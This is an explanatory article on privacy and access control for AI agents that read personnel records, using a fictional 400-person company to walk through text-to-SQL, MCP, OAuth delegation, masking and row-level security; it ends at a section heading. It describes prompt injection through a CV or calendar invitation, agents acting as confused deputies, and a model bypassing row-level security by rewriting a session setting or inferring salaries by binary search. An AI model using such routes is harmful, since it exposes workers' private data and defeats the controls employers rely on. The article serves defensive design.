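# AI agents with access to personnel records: privacy risks and access control

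## How an agent reaches personnel data

An AI agent with access to personnel records is a language model that an employer has connected to the systems holding data about its staff, so that people can ask questions or order changes in plain language. An employee might ask how much leave remains, or a payroll officer might have the agent correct a bank account number. A personnel record is any data an employer holds about an identifiable worker, such as pay, absence, reviews, health or bank details. HR software has long controlled which screens each person can open. An agent complicates this because it reads the records on the person's behalf, and often reads much more than it shows. The privacy questions therefore concern both what the agent can read and where that data goes afterwards.

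### The loop and the tool call

A language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a database by itself. To make an agent, developers run the model in a loop. Software gives the model the user's request and a list of available actions. The model chooses an action, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the task is done. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) describes this cycle and notes that the user never sees the intermediate steps of a longer plan.

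An agent acts on an outside system through tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and supply its arguments, such as `get_leave_balance(employee_id=217)`. The model only proposes the operation, according to the developers' site AI Engineer, and ordinary application code performs it and returns the result. Much privacy engineering depends on this separation, because the code can refuse the request, narrow it, or attach the identity of the person asking. Whatever text the model has read, it receives only what the code fetches.

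### Three routes to the data

The first route is a database query. The model translates a question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and the database returns the matching rows. This technique, called text-to-SQL, appeals to employers because nobody has to foresee the question. That also makes it risky, since a query with one condition missing can return the whole workforce instead of one person. Channel Insider's *Workday Intros New Developer Capabilities for Enterprise AI Agents* reports, for example, that Workday, a large vendor of HR and finance software, offers developers direct SQL access to live data.

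Employers keep much of their information about staff in contracts, review letters and grievance minutes, which an agent reaches through document search, or retrieval. Software splits the documents into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the passages closest to the question and adds them to the model's input. Access is harder to control for files than for tables. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that file data usually carries no access rules of its own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. A single file may also mix harmless and sensitive information. *ACCESS DENIED INC* (Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar, 2025) gives the example of an HR document that contains job descriptions and office addresses alongside performance reports. If the agent can read the whole document, a manager's question can bring up reports on another department's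 staff, but withholding it also keeps the job descriptions from the agent.

The remaining route is a call to an HR application, which offers operations such as "show leave balance" and can apply its own rules before returning data. Many such calls now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Model Context Protocol (2025) defines the "host" as the application that contains the model, the "client" as a connector inside the host, and the "server" as the service that provides data and functions. The client requests a list of tools from the server. In the July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026) allows a server to vary that list according to the caller's authorization, so a payroll tool can be left off the list sent to a recruiter's agent. This feature is optional, so an employer cannot assume that a given MCP server uses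 it.

The route an agent uses affects how much data the model handles. Workday gives the example of a person asking an agent to "Request time off next Friday". An agent that works out the logic itself has to check the calendar, budgets, policies and the person's balance. With a purpose-built tool, it makes one call, and Workday's software checks the balance, routes the approval and updates the record. Most of the intermediate data can then stay inside the HR system.

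### What employers already use

SAP, the German business-software company, introduced its assistant Joule in 2023. For the first half of 2026, SAP describes a network of agents across its HR suite, SuccessFactors, covering areas such as recruiting, payroll, workforce administration and performance. Employees can ask Joule to explain their latest pay statement or compare it with the previous one, according to SAP's release notes. In its guide to the 2026 Sapphire conference, SAP scheduled thirteen HR assistants for general availability in June, including those for payroll, compensation and recruiting.

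In March 2026 Workday launched Sana, a conversational interface to its software, along with a Self-Service Agent that it says has more than 300 skills in areas like pay, time and absence (Workday, 2026). The company's sample requests include "How many vacation days do I have left?" and a change of home address. In June it announced tools that let agents reach HR and finance data over MCP (Workday, 2026). By October Sana had become the home screen of Workday's applications and also worked inside Microsoft Teams, Slack and several AI assistants (Whiting, 2026, *Workday Launches AI Agent Deluge, Acquires Agentic Identity Startup*). One of those assistants is Anthropic's Claude. According to *Workday & Anthropic link AI tools for HR & finance* (Salivio, 2026), users will be able to start a task in either product and keep the same permissions. Workday's MCP server has 275 tools that read data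 and 54 that write or delete it, according to *Workday headless* (Blanco, 2026), which retells a report from The New Stack.

Nearly all of this information comes from the vendors or from journalists relaying their claims. It is good evidence that the products exist and that customers have them, but it doesn't measure how often an agent shows someone the wrong record. Workday says an agent acting for a user can reach only what the user's own account can reach, but the only test of this that Blanco could point to was Workday's own demonstration.

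### A company of 400 people

A fictional company makes the mechanics easier to follow. Tarnbrook makes garden tools and employs 400 people. It keeps four tables, linked by employee number:

- `employees`: name, department, manager
- `compensation`: salary, bonus, bank account
- `absence`: dates, reason
- `reviews`: rating, text

Four people use its agent. Joan Birtles works in the warehouse, and Piotr Wrona is her line manager. Hamid Sael recruits new staff, and Greta Lund runs the payroll. Tarnbrook's rules let them read the following:

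| Role | employees | compensation | absence | reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | all rows | own row | own rows | own rows |
| Line manager | all rows | own row | own rows; dates only for direct reports | own rows and those of direct reports |
| Recruiter | all rows | own row | own rows | own rows |
| Payroll officer | all rows | all rows | all rows | own rows |

This is an example of role-based access control (RBAC), which grants permissions to roles and assigns people to roles. If Greta moves to another department, an administrator removes her from the payroll role, and she loses access to other people's salaries. Roles alone are not enough to apply the table's "own row" and "direct reports" entries, which depend on the individual. For these, the software has to identify the person asking as Joan, not just as an employee.

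Least privilege is the principle that a program should hold only the permissions its current task needs. To answer a question about Joan's leave, the agent needs to read only Joan's rows in `absence`. If Tarnbrook gives it a login that can read all four tables in full, Tarnbrook has broken the principle, even if nothing goes wrong. With those extra permissions, a misdirected step can reach data far beyond the request.

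In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, called contextual integrity, privacy is kept when information flows as the norms of its setting allow. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Suppose Joan tells payroll that she missed a day for counselling, so that her sick pay is correct. Telling Piotr this while he is writing her review would violate those norms, even though it is true and has never left the company. Tarnbrook's table partly enforces the norms by showing Piotr the dates of absences without the reasons. But it doesn't account for purpose. Greta may read all 400 salaries to run the payroll, and she has the same access when she is only curious about a neighbour.

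### One question, followed to its answer

Joan types: "How many leave days do I have?" Tarnbrook grants 25 a year. The agent's software puts her question into the model's input, along with her employee number, 217, the leave allowance and a description of the `absence` table. The model then writes a query:

```sql
SELECT start_date, end_date, reason
FROM absence
WHERE employee_id = 217
  AND start_date >= '2026-01-01';
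```

Anyone who can read the query learns that someone looked up employee 217's absences and, from the column names, that Tarnbrook records the reasons for them.

The database returns six rows. Three record annual leave totalling nine working days, two record sick days for migraine, and one records a counselling appointment. The query included the reason for each absence so that the model could tell leave from sickness. A better query would have added up the annual leave days inside the database and returned only the total.

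All six rows now enter the model's input. If another company hosts the model, this sends Joan's health data outside Tarnbrook's systems. The rows may also stay in the input for the rest of the conversation, where they can affect answers to unrelated questions. AI Engineer points out that the host application can coordinate several systems without showing the model every intermediate result. Ordinary code could therefore avoid these problems by doing the subtraction and passing only the balance to the model.

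The agent's software also logs the query, the rows and the model's output so that engineers can trace faults. Those engineers can read Joan's rows from the `absence` table in the log, even if they have no right to open the table itself. *Self-Service Agent*, a fact sheet about Workday's agent that appears outside the company's website and whose origin is unconfirmed, describes one safeguard, in which reviewers see contributed agent traces only after de-identification.

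Many agents also use memory to carry information from one session to the next. An agent might store the note "Joan has counselling appointments" to help with scheduling later. Lahjouji and Colaco warn that data from one session can surface in a different user's session. According to the fact sheet, Workday's agent keeps context within a single chat thread for up to 30 days and does not carry it across threads, which prevents that kind of leak.

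Finally Joan gets her reply: 16 days. It contains nothing about her health and nothing she may not know.

A filter that inspects replies for sensitive content would correctly let this one through, because the reply doesn't mention the counselling appointment. But by then the appointment has appeared in the returned rows and the model's input, and copies may remain in a log and in memory. The filter also cannot recall data that has already gone to a model host, or to an outside calendar service in the arguments of a tool call. Lahjouji and Colaco cite a benchmark of systems with several cooperating agents in which the internal channels raised total exposure well above the level visible in the output.

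In Joan's case, the agent read only her own rows, but some questions require it to read colleagues' records too. Workday gives the example of an employee who asks, "Can I take the first week of August off?" To answer properly, the agent needs the employee's leave balance, the company holidays, any dates the department has blocked, and colleagues' absences, which show whether the team is already short that week. If Joan asked this, she might see only the word "yes", but the agent would have read about colleagues who took no part in the conversation and won't be told about it.

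### Reading and writing, accident and attack

So far the agent has only had query access, which lets it read records. Write access lets it change them, and in practice reading quickly leads to writing. Workday's *Meet Self-Service Agent* (2026) shows a sample answer in which the agent reports that 12 of 25 vacation days remain and drafts a request for 21 December to 1 January that would use eight of them. Another Workday product page also lists editing and cancelling requests. The two kinds of access cause different kinds of harm. Piotr can't be made to forget a diagnosis he has read, but Greta can correct a wrong bank account number if she notices it before payday. Employers can also grant the two separately. The fact sheet sorts skills into a "base" tier, which retrieves information such as payslips, and an "advanced" tier, which submits requests or updates personal data.

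Accidents and attacks also need separate treatment. An accident happens without anyone intending harm, as when the model leaves out the condition on `employee_id` and 400 people's absences end up in its input. In an attack, someone tries to obtain or alter a record. Hamid might rephrase a question about a colleague's salary until the agent reveals it, or a job applicant might hide text in a CV that the model mistakes for instructions (prompt injection). Tarnbrook can estimate the rate of accidents by testing the agent on a large sample of ordinary questions. That rate is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker searches for the one phrasing that works and then reuses it. In both cases, the damage depends on what the agent can reach. An agent with wider permissions than the person it serves can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority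 on behalf of someone who lacks it.

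## Whose permissions the agent uses

An agent sends every database query under some login, and that login's permissions determine what the database returns, regardless of the conversation that led to the query. An employer must therefore choose whose login the agent uses. It can give the agent its own account, let it use the login of the person who built it, or have each user delegate their access to the agent.

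Suppose Joan Birtles types: "What does Hamid Sael earn?" Tarnbrook's rules let her read her own row in `compensation` and nobody else's. The model writes the same query whatever the login:

```sql
SELECT c.salary
FROM compensation c
JOIN employees e ON e.employee_id = c.employee_id
WHERE e.name = 'Hamid Sael';
```

We also assume that the database enforces Tarnbrook's rules for all staff through row-level security, which limits the rows each user's queries can read.

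### One question under three logins

A service account is a login that belongs to a program rather than a person. Tarnbrook's IT department can't foresee what staff will ask, so it creates an account called `hr_agent` and lets it read all four tables in full. Joan's question reaches the database as a request from `hr_agent`, with no mention of Joan. That account is allowed to read `compensation`, so the database returns one row, containing the figure 41,500.

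Now only the model can keep Joan from seeing the number. It may have instructions not to reveal colleagues' pay, and it will usually follow them. But in their research review, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that instructions and training cannot be the only control, because an access check has to work every time and a model complies only with some probability.

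Employers use such accounts anyway because they are quick to set up. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, notes that the fastest way to get an agent working is often a long-lived API key, a secret string that a program presents in place of a password. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and keys tend to turn up in configuration files and logs.

In the second arrangement, the agent uses a person's login. Greta Lund builds an agent to speed up her payroll work, connects it to the database with her own password, and shares it in the company chat. Joan's question now reaches the database as a request from Greta, who is allowed to read every salary, so the database returns the 41,500. Its log records that Greta looked up Hamid's pay. NIST says that giving an agent one's own credentials is common, and warns that it leaves nobody clearly accountable for what the agent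 does.

With delegated access, the agent acts for a named user and should be able to do only what that user may do. If Joan signs in and asks for Hamid's salary, the request carries both her name and the agent's. The database applies Joan's rules, which hide every row in `compensation` except hers, and returns nothing. The agent might then wrongly tell Joan that Hamid has no salary on record. A clear "not permitted" from the HR system would prevent that mistake. Either way, the model never receives the figure, so Joan can't get it by rephrasing her question.

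The results vary more than one question suggests. Had Hamid built the shared agent with his own login, Joan could read his salary through it but not her own:

| Joan asks for the salary of | Service account | Greta's login | Hamid's login | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamid | returned | returned | returned | no rows |
| Joan herself | returned | returned | no rows | returned |
| Piotr | returned | returned | no rows | no rows |

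Only the last column matches Tarnbrook's rules.

Delegated access can still fail when the agent's request reaches the database. An agent often connects to the database through an MCP server, and MCP does not fully standardize how that server signs in to the system behind it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) points out this gap in a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards. If Tarnbrook's MCP server checks Joan's identity and then queries the database as `hr_agent`, the database returns Hamid's salary just as before. According to Surapani and colleagues, the July 2026 revision of MCP still governs only the connection between client and server. An employer who hears that an agent "uses the employee's permissions" should ask which login is used to query the database.

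### Hardy's compiler

Security engineers have known about this kind of failure for decades. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers used a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file there.

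The directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some people had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory contained other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one was added. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler its extra permission. Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler held authority from both the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

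Tymshare added a command that let the compiler declare whose authority it was using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two authorities. Hardy preferred a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

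Tarnbrook makes almost the same mistake with its service account. Joan supplies a name, as the customer did, and the agent looks it up using permissions she doesn't have. She needn't intend any harm. The problem is also harder to find in an agent. Tymshare's programmers could, in principle, check every point where the compiler opened a file, but an agent has no fixed list of such points because a model chooses each action based on the text it is given. Surapani and colleagues add that authority in an agent system is spread across people, employers, models and services, and that the request that misdirects the agent may be in a document or email rather than typed by a user. They think capabilities could rule out confused deputies by design, but they found no agent framework that applies them from end to end.

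### Why permissions should intersect

Hardy's compiler could write whatever the customer could write and, in addition, whatever Tymshare let it write. Its permissions added up. A safer agent needs the opposite, where each source of authority limits the others:

effective permission = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may do ∩ what the user delegated

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, so an action is allowed only if it appears in all three sets. Suppose Greta asks the agent to check the warehouse's September bonuses against the approved list. Greta may read all of `compensation`, but Tarnbrook has barred the agent from the bank account column, whoever is asking. Greta's request covers bonuses in one department for one month, so the agent may read those bonuses and nothing else in the table.

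Each set prevents a different failure. If the agent ignored the user's own rights, Joan could get the same list by asking for it. If the agent had no limits of its own, any vaguely worded request from Greta could bring bank details into the model's input. And if the agent could use everything Greta may read, it might retrieve all 400 salaries to check a few dozen bonuses.

In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary to an outside address. The agent proposes a salary lookup. A check of the user's permissions would allow this, since most people may read their own salary. The software blocks the lookup because the user delegated only calendar reading and because untrusted text prompted the lookup. The example is an illustration, not a test of a running product,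 but it shows why limiting an agent to its user's permissions isn't enough.

When the agent hands part of a job to a sub-agent, another model-driven program working for it, the sub-agent must have no permissions that the main agent lacks. It can have fewer. A sub-agent that only compares two lists of bonuses doesn't need the `reviews` table, so it shouldn't inherit a login that opens it. Some tokens enforce this limit mathematically. A macaroon, for instance, is a digital pass to which a holder can add restrictions, such as "bonuses only" or "for ten minutes", that later holders cannot remove.

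The intersection rule blocks some reasonable questions, because answering them requires data the user may not read. Joan's earlier question about taking the first week of August off depends on her colleagues' absences, which her agent can't read under the rule. Tarnbrook could write a small program with its own service account that reads the dates and returns only "yes" or "no", and give Joan permission to call it. It shouldn't open the `absence` table to all staff. Like Hardy's compiler, which needed its own authority to write its statistics, the program is a deputy, but it can answer only one kind of question. Service accounts are useful in this way when their rights are narrow.

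### OAuth scopes and token exchange

The usual way to delegate access is OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a person grant an application limited access without giving it a password. An authorization server checks who the person is and issues a token, a piece of data that the application presents with each request. The token lists one or more scopes, which are permission labels such as `hr.read`. The system holding the data checks the token before returning any data.

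An agent often needs a different token for each system it calls. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the standard also known as RFC 8693, define how to trade one for another. When Joan asks her question, the agent's software sends the authorization server a token that identifies Joan and, optionally, one that identifies the agent. It names the HR system as the target and states the scope it wants. The server decides whether this agent may act for Joan. To help with that decision, Joan's token can carry a `may_act` field naming the programs allowed to represent her. The server then issues a new token, which might contain:

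```json
{
  "sub": "joan.birtles",
  "act": { "sub": "hr-agent" },
  "aud": "https://hr.tarnbrook.example",
  "scope": "hr.read",
  "exp": 1796428860
}
```

Here `sub` is the person whose permissions apply, `act` is the program acting for that person, `aud` is the system that should accept the token, and `exp` is when the token expires. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

The `act` field distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If the server leaves it out, the HR system receives a token that identifies only Joan, and cannot distinguish her actions from her agent's. The standard allows both delegation and impersonation. South argues that delegation should replace impersonation, because agents now often act indistinguishably from their users and the logs can't show who did what.

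Token exchange can be used to apply the intersection rule, but it doesn't enforce it. Jones and colleagues say only that a new token might have a narrower scope than the old one, and they leave the decision to local policy. A carelessly configured server could therefore give a sub-agent broader permissions than the main agent had. Cancelling the original token also doesn't automatically cancel the tokens derived from it. A token can list every agent that handled the request, but the standard requires the receiving system to base its decision on the current agent and treat earlier ones as information only. If an unapproved agent passed Joan's request to an approved one, the token would list the unapproved agent, but the HR system could not refuse the request on that ground without violating the standard.

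A scope such as `hr.read` is also a very imprecise description of what someone asked for. It covers both Joan's leave balance and every salary in the company. It doesn't specify an employee, a column or a purpose, and it doesn't limit the number of lookups or who may receive the result. It lasts until the token expires, even if the agent has already answered. Surapani and colleagues make the same complaint about scopes such as `files.read`. Tarnbrook's rules fill some of these gaps by confining Joan to her own rows. They help less with Greta, whose token is the same whether she is running the payroll or looking up a neighbour.

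A newer OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, replaces the label with structured details, so a request could specify "annual leave, employee 217, this year". Some component must then translate Joan's sentence into those details. If the model does this, a mistake or manipulation can lead it to request too much access, and the HR system cannot independently check what Joan wanted. Surapani and colleagues consider this translation an unsolved problem. The July 2026 revision of MCP is more modest, with an agent starting from a narrow scope and requesting a wider one when an operation needs it. Narrowing permissions for each task requires additional mechanisms like these, but even a perfect token can pass on only the rights the user already has.

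### When the user's own rights are wrong

Suppose Greta moves to purchasing in May, and the administrator forgets to remove her payroll role. In October she asks the agent why her new team is over budget. Because wages are part of the answer and her login still has access to `compensation`, the agent reads her new colleagues' salaries. Greta learns what they earn, even though the delegation works as designed.

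An employee may still have access to payroll records that she no longer needs. She has no reason to open them and may have forgotten that she can, but an agent using her permissions tries whatever sources look useful. NIST describes the gradual build-up of unneeded permissions as an old problem that agents will make worse, because they work faster than people and may pursue a goal through data that nobody expected them to use. A salary spreadsheet shared with the whole company by mistake creates the same risk.

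The remedy is to update access rights routinely, which depends partly on HR. Many employers use SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts, to update access rights from the HR system when people join, move or leave. If HR enters Greta's transfer three weeks late, she and her agent keep payroll access for those three weeks. South recommends managing agents in the same way, and deleting a retired agent's identity as well as cancelling its passwords and tokens. A draft extension of SCIM would give each agent its own entry with a named owner.

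Delegated access is also designed for an agent that serves one person at a time. If Piotr adds the agent to the warehouse team's chat channel and asks when Joan will be back, his permissions allow the agent to answer, but everyone in the channel can read the reply. Tarnbrook could limit the agent to what every member may see, but it could then read little beyond the `employees` table. South reports that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by people with different permissions.

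### Five layers of authority and seven requirements

Surapani and colleagues arrange the parties with a say in a query into a "principal hierarchy", where a principal is anyone or anything whose authority counts when access is decided. Layer 0 is the human user or the person the data describes. Layer 1 is the organization that deploys the agent, here Tarnbrook, which sets policy and supplies the credentials. Layer 2 is the main agent, layer 3 is its sub-agents, and layer 4 is the tools, databases and applications that carry out the calls. Authority should start with the human at layer 0 and narrow as it passes down the layers.

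The scheme fits personnel data imperfectly because it puts the user and the data subject in the same layer. Joan is both when she asks about her own leave, but when she asks about Hamid's pay, her interests oppose his. The hierarchy doesn't specify how his objection would affect the decision, so Tarnbrook has to represent his interests through its own rules at layer 1.

From the failures they found in the literature, the reviewers derive seven requirements:

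| Requirement | What it demands | Example at Tarnbrook |
|---|---|---|
| R1 Attributability | A verified chain links each call to a person | The HR system can tell that Joan prompted the query |
| R2 Explicit delegation | The permission states operations, records, recipients, time and purpose | Greta's agent may check warehouse bonuses for September |
| R3 Monotonic attenuation | No step passes on more than it received | A sub-agent comparing bonuses cannot open `reviews` |
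| R4 Aggregation bounds | The task limits what the agent learns from all its calls together | Permitted averages don't combine to reveal Hamid's salary |
| R5 Temporal validity | Permission follows the life of the task, and someone can revoke it midway | Greta cancels the check and access stops |
| R6 Runtime enforcement | Independent software checks each call before it runs | A gateway blocks a query for bank accounts |
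| R7 Tamper-resistant audit | Reliable records connect each action to a person | Tarnbrook can establish who looked up Hamid's pay |

Surapani and colleagues compared the requirements with ten families of security mechanism, including OAuth, role-based access control and sandboxing, and found R4 the least satisfied. Eight families offered nothing for R4, and two offered partial help: information-flow control, which tracks where sensitive data travels, and tokens that record the history of an action. R4 is hard to meet because ordinary access checks evaluate one call at a time, while an agent can combine the answers from several calls that may each be harmless and learn something the user isn't allowed to know.

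They also applied the list to systems that organizations can deploy today. An MCP server with OAuth, used within one company, does fairly well on R2, R5 and R6. They rate it only partial on R1 because, in their reading, the token doesn't identify the person the agent acts for. Amazon's Bedrock Agents run under a service role, so Amazon's logs reliably identify the agent but not the person behind it. When one Bedrock agent calls another, the second uses permissions attached to the role rather than a narrower set of the permissions the user delegated. Neither system provides R3 or R4.

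The reviewers based these ratings on 89 sources and the products' documentation, not on attacks against live systems. Two of them scored the mechanisms separately and initially disagreed on nine of seventy ratings. A score of "none" means they found nothing in this material, so a product could have a solution that its maker hasn't published. Their advice for small deployments needs adjusting for HR. They suggest a single company with one agent and a fixed set of tools can start with R1, R6 and R7 and add the rest later. But one agent and one pay table are enough to work out a salary from permitted averages, so Tarnbrook would need R4 from the first day.

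### Work on standards

Standards bodies are still defining the problem. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an agent should prove that it acts for someone, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can predict which actions the agent will need. They also asked how to judge whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, which is the issue behind R4. The proposed project would cover agents used inside organizations but not retrieval-augmented generation (answering from retrieved documents), so it would exclude some searches over personnel files.

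The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference session description, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has since released a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is the page's term for AI). In November 2026, the centre was still gathering feedback and had not yet produced its planned practice guide.

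Individual contributors to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, have proposed fixes. One draft (IETF, 2026) would preserve the user's identity throughout a request and make it part of each access decision. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the acting agent across several kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) addresses requests that pass through several agents, for which token exchange has no common validation rules. All three are drafts and may change or lapse.

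Tarnbrook doesn't need to wait for them. South judges that existing OAuth tools work well when an employee is present, the agent uses internal systems, and one organization controls the logins. Joan's question meets all three conditions. The gaps matter more if Tarnbrook's agent hands work to an outside payroll provider's agent, because the two companies may not share a login system or a vocabulary for permissions.

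### Agents that employees build

Besides using officially deployed agents, staff can now build their own. *Employee-built AI agents have access to HR data, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a September 2026 survey of more than 1,100 full-time workers by Clutch, an online marketplace for business services. In the survey, 64% of workers had tried to build an agent, and 95% of those who tried succeeded. Among the successful builders, 91% said their agents had access to company data, and 49% mentioned employee or HR data. This means that about 30% of everyone surveyed had connected an agent to employee or HR data if the 49% refers to all successful builders, or about 27% if it refers only to those whose agents had access to company data.

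Forty-nine percent of builders also said their agent had sent something it shouldn't have, and 42% said it had wrongly deleted or changed something. Yet 74% said they knew exactly what data their agents could reach. Clutch doubts this confidence is always justified, because an agent connected to several tools may have more access than its builder realizes.

Clutch has a commercial interest in the subject. On an earlier survey page, it lists Hicklen, the Clutch analyst quoted in the coverage, as its content marketing manager and invites readers to compare AI agencies. The high share of workers who had tried to build an agent also suggests a sample heavy in office staff, or a definition of "agent" loose enough to include simple automations. The survey supports the claim that employees are connecting agents to HR data, but it is weak evidence of how many do so across the workforce.

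The reported figures also don't show whose login these agents use or who else can query them. "Employee or HR data" might mean the builder's own payslip or the whole payroll. If an agent uses Greta's login and only she can query it, it reads nothing she couldn't already read, though it may send the data to an outside model. If she adds the same agent to the company chat, Joan can use it to look up every salary Greta can see. A survey would be more useful if it asked whether people share their agents.

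Banning home-made agents may only lead people to hide them. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy approval procedures push people toward building more unregistered agents, which they call shadow agents. They recommend making registration easy and supplying narrow credentials on request, so that the approved route takes less effort than the unapproved one. Under this approach, IT could give Greta's agent its own identity within minutes, and when she shared the agent with Joan, Joan's questions would run under Joan's permissions.

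## Database queries written by the model

Delegated access determines whose permissions apply, but the system still has to enforce them on each query. In ordinary HR software, programmers write the queries in advance and can test each one. With text-to-SQL, the model writes a new query for every question, and usually nobody reviews it before it runs. The limits on rows and columns could come from the model that writes the query, from a checker that inspects it, or from the database that runs it.

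### From question to query

To write a query, the model needs the question and the database's schema, but it doesn't need to see any records. The schema lists the tables, their columns and the links between them. The model writes the query one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Researchers usually grade text-to-SQL by execution accuracy. They run the model's query and a reference query written by an expert, then compare the results. This measure doesn't account for whether the user is allowed to see the data, so a query that returns accurate salaries to an unauthorized user still counts as correct.

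Suppose Piotr Wrona is planning next year's budget and types: "What do people in the warehouse earn?" Tarnbrook's rules let him read every row of `employees`, but only his own row of `compensation`. The model writes:

```sql
SELECT e.name, c.salary
FROM employees e
JOIN compensation c ON c.employee_id = e.employee_id
WHERE e.department = 'Warehouse';
```

This is a correct translation of the question. The warehouse has 60 staff, including Piotr, and he may see one of the 60 salaries.

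### One query under five controls

| Control | What Piotr gets |
|---|---|
| Rule in the prompt | All 60 salaries, if the model writes the query anyway |
| Parser that checks columns | All 60 salaries or nothing, depending on how Tarnbrook words the rule |
| Restricted view | An error, or his own salary if the model queries the view instead |
| Column masking | 60 names, each with a salary of 0 |
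| Row-level security | His own name and salary |

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the model's instructions, such as "Line managers may read only their own pay." The model might refuse, or it might add the condition `c.employee_id = 88`, where 88 is Piotr's employee number. It might also write the query unchanged. If the agent's login can read the whole table, the database would then return all 60 salaries.

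A parser is a program that breaks a query into its grammatical parts. Before the query runs, the parser can list every column it uses: `name`, `department` and `employee_id` from `employees`, and `salary` and `employee_id` from `compensation`. Ordinary code can then check this list against the rules and give the same result every time. But Tarnbrook's rule on pay depends on whose row is being read, which a list of columns doesn't show. If the checker lets Piotr use `salary` because he may read his own, the query passes and exposes the pay of everyone in the warehouse. If it forbids the column, Piotr can't look up his own pay.

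*Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) proposes putting the parser in the database driver, the software that carries queries to the database, so that it works without the agent's cooperation. The parser records which columns each result came from, and this record stays with the result if the agent saves it to memory. If Greta Lund's agent stores the average warehouse salary and Piotr's agent finds it a week later, the software can still tell that the figure came from `salary` and withhold it, as long as the record is complete.

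A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. Tarnbrook could create one called `my_pay` that contains only the signed-in user's row, and remove the agent's access to `compensation` itself. Piotr's query would then fail, but a model that knows about the view could query `my_pay` and return his own salary. The name also helps the model explain why it can't show anyone else's salary. Google Cloud's *Parameterized secure views* describes such a design for questions in plain language. Each query can read only the columns the developer has listed and the rows associated with the person asking. According to Google Cloud, the application passes that person's identity separately from the query, so the model can't change it by writing different SQL.

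Column masking keeps the rows but disguises the values. In SQL Server, the default mask replaces a number with 0, according to Microsoft's documentation, *Dynamic data masking*. The mask also applies to calculations, so if Piotr asked for the average warehouse salary, he would get 0, and an agent could easily report that as fact. Administrators can lift the mask from a column but not from a single row, so Piotr couldn't see his own pay either.

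Masking is also easy to get around, because the database still filters on the real values:

```sql
SELECT e.name
FROM employees e
JOIN compensation c ON c.employee_id = e.employee_id
WHERE c.salary BETWEEN 41000 AND 42000;
```

Hamid Sael earns 41,500, so his name appears in the result. Piotr now knows Hamid's salary to within 500, although the query never displays a salary. An agent that halves the range with each query could find any whole-number salary below 131,072 in 17 queries, since 2¹⁷ = 131,072. Microsoft gives a similar example and recommends masking only as protection against accidental exposure. *Dynamic Data Masking* (MadhumitaTripathyMSFT, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Azure SQL blog, calls this expected behaviour.

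Microsoft's training page *Implement Dynamic Data Masking* says that employers who use masking should also limit unplanned queries. Microsoft's *Masking Sensitive Data in Azure SQL* (2026) calls masking especially valuable for a database that an AI agent reaches through MCP. The 2026 advice suits an agent with a few fixed queries better than one that uses text-to-SQL, because every text-to-SQL query is unplanned.

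Row-level security makes the database choose the rows. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, Tarnbrook could write:

```sql
ALTER TABLE compensation ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_pay ON compensation
FOR SELECT
USING (employee_id = current_setting('app.employee_id')::int);
```

The database now applies this condition to every query that reads `compensation`, so Piotr gets only his own row however the model words the query. A second policy can open the whole table to payroll officers. If an administrator enables row security but forgets to write a policy, queries return no rows, according to PostgreSQL's documentation, so the mistake causes missing data instead of a leak. The table's owner is normally exempt from the policies, so the agent must not log in as the owner.

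A model that can run any SQL can get around the policy above. The policy reads the employee number from a session setting, `app.employee_id`, which the agent's software fills in when Piotr signs in, and the model can change this setting to Hamid's number. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) lists writable settings like this one among the ways to bypass an otherwise sound design. Tarnbrook can avoid the problem by tying the policy to the database login, or by passing the identity separately as Google does.

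*The Stochastic Deputy* also warns about joins between a filtered table and an unfiltered one. If Tarnbrook limited `employees` to Piotr's direct reports but left `compensation` open, the join would return their salaries. Each table that holds personal data needs its own policy.

### Safe rows, misleading answers

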